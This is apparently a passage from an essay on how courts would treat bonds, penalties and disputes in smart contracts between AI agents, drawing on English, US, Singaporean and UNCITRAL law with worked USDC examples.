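Someone then has to examine that evidence. Schneier (2025), in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, calls smart contracts "a dumb idea" because he sees human process as a security feature. This is a good argument for having a person review disputed penalties, but reviewing every job would remove much of the benefit of automation. If a review costs 40 USDC and the loser pays for it, an operator with 198 USDC at stake gains on average by requesting one if its chance of winning is above about 17 per cent. If the bond is 180 USDC and 360 USDC is at stake, that threshold falls to 10 per cent.

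The contract can limit the reviewer's power by allowing only a few outcomes, such as paying the operator, refunding the principal or dividing the money between them. A corrupt reviewer could then favour one side but couldn't send the money to anyone else. The parties should also agree in advance on how to appeal. *Agent Contestability Bindings* (Pinto, 2026) drafts a standard format for such terms, which covers the forum, the filing period and the effect of a challenge. It is an Internet-Draft, so it has no more official standing than PACT.

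### When a bond is an unenforceable penalty

If the code and the verdict are both correct, the operator can only object that the term itself is unfair. Many legal systems let the parties agree in advance on compensation for a breach, so they don't have to prove the loss later. English and American courts refuse to enforce a sum meant to punish, but they use different tests to identify one.

The leading English case is Cavendish v Makdessi, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. A businessman who had sold a stake in an advertising group broke his promise not to compete with it, and so lost his contractual right to large further payments. The court upheld the term. It held that a clause is a penalty if the burden it imposes is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the other side in having the promise kept. In a case decided at the same time, the court also upheld an £85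 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing directly, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free.

US rules vary by state but usually tie the agreed sum more closely to the principal's loss. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, the sum must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. An unreasonably large sum is a penalty, and courts won't enforce it.

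Suppose the data transformation contract has a price of 180 USDC and a bond of 180 USDC. If the file fails, the principal gets back the price and receives the whole bond. If a replacement would cost 230 USDC and the delay another 130 USDC, the principal's loss beyond the refund is (230 − 180) + 130 = 180 USDC. The bond equals this loss, so courts in both countries would probably treat it as agreed compensation.

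Now suppose a failure costs the principal only 10 USDC. A US court might well call the same bond a penalty, unless the parties had reasonably expected a much larger loss. In England, the principal could argue that it needs the bond to deter cheating, because with a detection probability of 0.5, 180 USDC is the smallest bond that deters an operator whose costs are unknown. The car park case gives this argument some support, but it concerned a modest public charge. A court might also find that the principal could have protected itself by paying for a better test.

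The deterrence formula and the American rule therefore conflict. A lower chance of detection requires a larger bond, but it doesn't increase the loss from a failure that the verifier has caught. A principal that wants a large bond should write down a realistic estimate of its loss before signing and make the deduction depend on the seriousness of the failure. A contract that takes 180 USDC both for an empty file and for one missing a single row looks much more like punishment. Sending the money to a neutral account makes the term harder to defend as compensation, since the principal receives none of it.

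The blockchain project Moonbeam proposes paying the victim from the bond, up to the damage an adjudicator finds. This is close to ordinary damages and gives a court little to object to, but it weakens deterrence. If the damage is 10 USDC and the verifier catches half of all worthless files, a cheat loses 0.5 × (180 + 10) = 95 USDC on average, less than the 120 USDC it saves by not doing the work.

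Withholding the price is legally safer than taking a bond. The English rule applies only to what a party owes for breaking the contract, so a term that makes payment conditional on a passed test may fall outside it. However, courts look at substance as well as wording, and a party that puts money down beforehand still has some protection. In a 1993 appeal from Jamaica, the Privy Council ordered a seller of land to return a 25 per cent deposit, minus any actual loss, because the deposit was unreasonably large.

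### Who is bound when an agent accepts the terms

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't owe the money. Greenwood and Stern, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, recommend defining an agent's authority clearly, because under the law of agency its user is bound by what it does within that authority. Here the user is the operator when its agent takes a job, and the principal when its agent does the hiring. They also note that providers may try to describe their agents as mere infrastructure, which would leave the user responsible for every action.

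Under a uniform law that almost every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed its terms. The 2024 model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The model law has legal force only where it has been enacted.

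An agent might also accept absurd terms, for example by misreading a decimal point and signing for a bond of 1,800 USDC on the 180 USDC job. Under an optional provision of the model law, the principal couldn't rely on that acceptance if the operator couldn't reasonably have expected it and the principal knew this or should have known. The provision wouldn't help an operator that merely regrets a bad bargain.

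Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a similar problem in Quoine v B2C2 in 2020. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led to automatic trades at about 10 bitcoin for each ether, roughly 250 times the market price. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed that price as a fallback for when market data was missing. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, but the court held that it had no right to, and that B2C2 hadn't taken unfair advantage of a mistake. Since the software only followed its instructions, the majority looked at what the programmer knew or believed. Jonathan Mance dissented, arguing that any trader who saw the prices would have realised that something had gone badly wrong.

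That reasoning is hard to apply to a language model, whose operator may be unable to predict which terms it will accept. A court could examine the operator's prompt and what the operator knew about how the model tends to behave, but the majority's approach doesn't settle how much weight to give this evidence. The operator can reduce the risk with a hard limit on the bond its wallet can deposit. An instruction in the prompt is a weaker protection, because the other side can't see it and may be entitled to assume that the agent has ordinary authority.

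### What a court can do after the code has paid

The Law Commission, which advises the UK government on the law of England and Wales, concluded in 2021 that existing law could handle smart contracts. If a blockchain transaction can't be erased, a court can often achieve the same result by ordering the recipient to send the money back. It can also award damages, or freeze the recipient's assets while the case continues.

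The Law Commission also suggested interpreting coded terms as a reasonable person who understands code would. The parties could still disagree when the code does something the written terms don't mention, so they should state whether the text or the code prevails, and who bears the loss if the program malfunctions or receives false data. They should also include any right of reversal, because Quoine's defeat shows that a settlement service that corrects an obvious error without such a right may have to compensate whoever benefited from the error.

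All this requires a defendant whom the court can identify and reach. A wallet address may not reveal who received the bond, and if the contract destroyed the money, nobody has it to return. Even with a known defendant, a lawyer would quickly cost more than 180 USDC. Automatic payment shifts the burden of suing to the operator, which has to sue to get its bond back. Without it, the principal would have to sue to collect a penalty.

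For small jobs, the contract has to provide most of the protection. It could hold a forfeited bond for 14 days before paying it out, and longer if the operator files an appeal. At a return of 10 per cent a year, a 14-day delay would cost the recipient of 180 USDC about 0.69 USDC. The contract should also state each party's legal name and which country's law applies, so that an operator that has lost many bonds to the same faulty test can bring one claim for all of them.
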